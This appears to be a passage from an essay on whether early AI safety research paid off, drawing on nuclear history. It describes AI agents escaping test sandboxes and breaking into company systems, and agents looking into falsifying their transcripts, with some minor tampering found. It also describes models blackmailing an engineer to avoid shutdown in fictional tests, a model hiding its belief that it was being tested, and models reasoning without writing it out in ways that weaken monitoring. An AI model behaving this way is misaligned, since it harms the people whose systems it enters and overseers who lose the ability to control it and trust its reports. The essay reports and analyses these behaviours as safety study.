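Ord also thought that later tools might make the same research easier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested something close to this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same faults. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers' methods, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

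The contest favoured the agents, because eight hours is a short time for a person to develop a new method. Even so, someone who spent 2016 trying to fix flattery in AI models might have achieved more by waiting. The agents could work on these faults only because people had already written tests to measure them. Chen and colleagues chose these faults for that reason, and think it is more dangerous to give an automated researcher faults that are hard to measure.

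### Was the danger real?

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed computing environments meant to contain them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems after a faulty test setup connected the models to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests.

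Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Testers had deliberately switched off the Claude models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents do not show how often the models would misbehave for customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models because of the incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

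These near misses are much better evidence than biologists had at Asilomar. They show that models can knowingly take harmful actions that nobody asked for, but not that such behaviour will grow into a catastrophe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judged most current models to be fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

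### Interpretability: reading the model's numbers

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. The rules for this calculation emerge during training, so programmers can't read them as they would read ordinary software. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers mean.

In 2021 a group of researchers hoped to reverse-engineer whole models, and perhaps to anticipate "the safety problems of powerful future models that have not yet been built" (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Amodei later wrote, as Anthropic's chief executive, of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

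Two leading teams have since adopted more modest goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

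One of the more useful tools translates activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together:

activations → written description → reconstructed activations

The first copy writes the description, and the second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the pair's score, so a description that leaves out what the numbers contained should score poorly. But the score does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers had to check their findings by other methods. They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

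Anthropic also runs monitors based on such tools in its products. Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence, but they may soon be needed as one. Developers now catch misbehaviour largely by reading what a model writes while it works through a problem. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of a recent model less revealing than its predecessor's.

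The Hugging Face break-in showed how much investigators still depended on written reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked into how to falsify these transcripts, and METR found successful but minor tampering in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 for any mention of interpretability and found none. This doesn't prove that nobody looked inside the model, but METR could not even query it, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

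OpenAI was not running its monitoring system at the time of the incident. The company believes the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The incident is therefore poor evidence that monitoring does not work, though a physicist whom Henry heard speak took it as proof. As with Bert Dunn's memo before Three Mile Island, a useful precaution existed but was not in place.

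Some early interpretability research may also have tackled the wrong problem. Many researchers assumed that models pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, or basic computing unit, and spent years developing tools to separate them. Nick Cammarata, who helped popularise this idea through his research, now thinks it is mostly mistaken, though his view is still a working hypothesis. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises his essay, reporting that about 90% of the neurons Cammarata audited in one model seemed to have a single main job, and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than programs trained on labelled examples.

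Interpretability was therefore only partly ready when the danger appeared. The main resource it has used so far is the time of scarce specialists, who spent some of it on a goal that two of the best-known teams have put aside. Companies would have wanted to debug their products anyway, but they had less reason to pay for a decade of basic research before it could help with any product. The early work's clearest contribution is a group of experienced people who could change direction quickly.

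### Alignment training: reasons work better than examples

Alignment training tries to make a model behave well. Anthropic's early version consisted almost entirely of conversations. By 2025 its models were also using software tools and acting on their own, and in one set of fictional tests they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the alignment training had not covered such situations, so the models relied on what they had learned about AI characters from the rest of their training data, which included a lot of science fiction.

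The obvious remedy was to train the model on situations like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues compared that with other methods on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, by measuring how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a colleague.

| Training data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of test-like cases, with good behaviour | 15% |
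| A similar amount, with the model also explaining its values | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like material, even though in the advice examples a person faced the dilemma and the model only offered guidance. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. Models trained on test-like cases improved on the tests, but not as much elsewhere. Such training can make things worse overall, because the tests no longer reveal the fault even though most of it remains.

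The quality of the advice mattered. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave and why. When they skipped that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

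Anthropic used these methods, among others, in later models, so the research easily passes the test of use. But it came late for Claude 4, which Anthropic was selling before it understood the problem, and it did not prevent the break-ins of 2026. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. This is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some methods generalize better than training on the test, because Lindsey was describing how much even a large effort usually achieves.

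Anthropic had commercial reasons to stop its products from blackmailing people, and would surely have tried to even without this research. But a company in a hurry might have trained on the test and stopped when the score improved. The research deserves credit for showing why that would have been a mistake. Its direct cost was small, since 3 million tokens is about as much text as a few dozen novels.

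### Independent evaluation: access without authority

METR became a separate organisation in December 2023. It ran its early trials with AI companies under confidentiality agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needed. In October 2025 it published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an outside check on Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR warned that its methods would not yet hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

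Later reviews were sometimes critical. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on how much AI was speeding up its research did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed to show much. The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more limited. It was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not.

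In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as employees. The team received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but can still require some redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, by monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) at Apollo, proposes that outside evaluators working inside a company test specific safety claims, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of its models.

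The new access soon led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They were allowed to disclose this and to list the important kinds of evidence they had to leave out. That is better than how the AEC treated its own safety committee in 1956, when it kept the whole Fermi letter private. But readers still can't check METR's reasoning against most of the best evidence.

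Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any power it has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the companies they assess. METR only partly meets that standard, because it uses access and computing credits from the companies it studies.

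The hardest objection to answer is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal authority. METR can embarrass Anthropic, and its critical review in May shows that it is willing to, but it can't stop the company from training or releasing a model.

The benefit of early investment here was mainly an experienced team. METR had one ready when public concern led companies to give outsiders access, and would not have if it had started recruiting that autumn. The companies might have invited someone else, and Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio. But a new team would have had less practice at finding the weak points in a company's argument. Six people cost little compared with a large AI model. The timing was less good, because the team got close access only after the break-ins.

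### What the nuclear comparison can teach

Many researchers have looked to nuclear history for guidance on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that explicitly do so and sorts them into four areas.

| Area | A recurring lesson | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of the technology | Secrecy leaks, and rivals reject plans that lock in one country's lead | Governments controlled early nuclear work, while companies lead in AI |
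| International security | Rivals accept limits when each can badly hurt the other | AI has thousands of uses and is not one kind of weapon |
| International agreements | Control physical ingredients, such as uranium or computer chips | Chips are harder to detect, and anyone can copy a finished model |
| Domestic safety rules | Make developers show that risks are below a set limit, and report near misses | It is often unclear what counts as safe |

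Ord's later study of the atomic bomb, which Hatz discusses, contributed to the first area. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. Ord concluded that an AI company should not plan to do its safety research in a quiet period just before it builds a very powerful system, because its ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. This conclusion limits his 2014 advice to leave most specific research until the danger is closer.

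The most disputed proposal in the works Hatz reviewed is to create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Supporters like the agency's mix of safety standards, technical help and inspection. Critics reply that the agency has struggled to enforce its rules even for nuclear material, which is easier to find than software. Some researchers therefore want governments to track the advanced chips that large models need, since only a few companies make them.

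Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is valuable even where AI differs, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. That is true, but a comparison with almost any technology could be useful in that way. Three differences between the two technologies seem especially important for judging early safety research.

The most obvious difference between AI and nuclear power is how fast the technology changes. The LOFT test reactor took fifteen years to complete, and the plants it was meant to inform still had much the same design at the end. An AI experiment that took as long would end with models unlike any its planners had seen. Even Kutasov and colleagues, who published in 2026, ran most of their experiments on models from 2025.

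Another difference is that the AEC owned the first American reactors, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and most of the evidence about them. Outside researchers can study models that their makers have released, but they can usually access the most powerful ones only on the company's terms.

The third difference is that experts have no agreed account of how an AI catastrophe would happen. Reactor engineers argued about how likely a pipe was to break, but they agreed on what would follow if the emergency cooling failed, so they could build a fault tree. AI researchers can describe many possible disasters but don't agree on the steps that would lead to them. METR reports that when its evaluators and Anthropic's researchers looked at the same confidential evidence in October, much of it had several plausible interpretations. Without an agreed account, it is hard to say which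 safety research is still missing. But agreement can also mislead, as regulators learned from the stuck valve at Three Mile Island.

### Does safety research speed up AI?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which may bring the danger closer. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed in 2017, partly as safety work. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model without this training that was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success, and competitors rushed to catch up.

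Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), argues that it did little to speed up AI development because companies could have made useful products almost as well by training models to imitate good answers. He also thinks researchers needed a basic way to steer models before they could study harder problems. Both defenses are plausible, but Christiano has a stake in the question, and nobody can observe how AI would have developed after 2017 without RLHF.

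The acceleration belongs under the fifth test, as a cost. Suppose a piece of research removes a fraction *s* of the total danger but brings powerful AI forward by *t* months, and each lost month of other safety work would have removed a fraction *m*. The research is worth doing, roughly, if:

s > m × t

With invented figures of 5% for *s* and 2% for *m*, the research is worthwhile if it speeds up AI by one or two months, but not by three. The argument over human feedback is mostly about *t*. By the same reasoning, tools for detecting a model's hidden suspicions are a safer choice than a training method that makes the model more useful to everyone, although a company can also use the tools to improve its products.

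A second version of the objection is that safety research can make developers confident enough to take more risks. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which rivals race to develop a technology, and spending on safety can increase the total risk because each side feels able to release less mature systems sooner. Research on emergency cooling likewise let reactor owners raise their plants' power, but they needed regulators' permission, whereas AI companies mostly decide for themselves when their models are safe enough.

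The fear of speeding up rivals also affects what the public can learn about safety. When Anthropic redacted METR's evidence in November, it said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can tell how much of the redacted evidence would have helped a rival.
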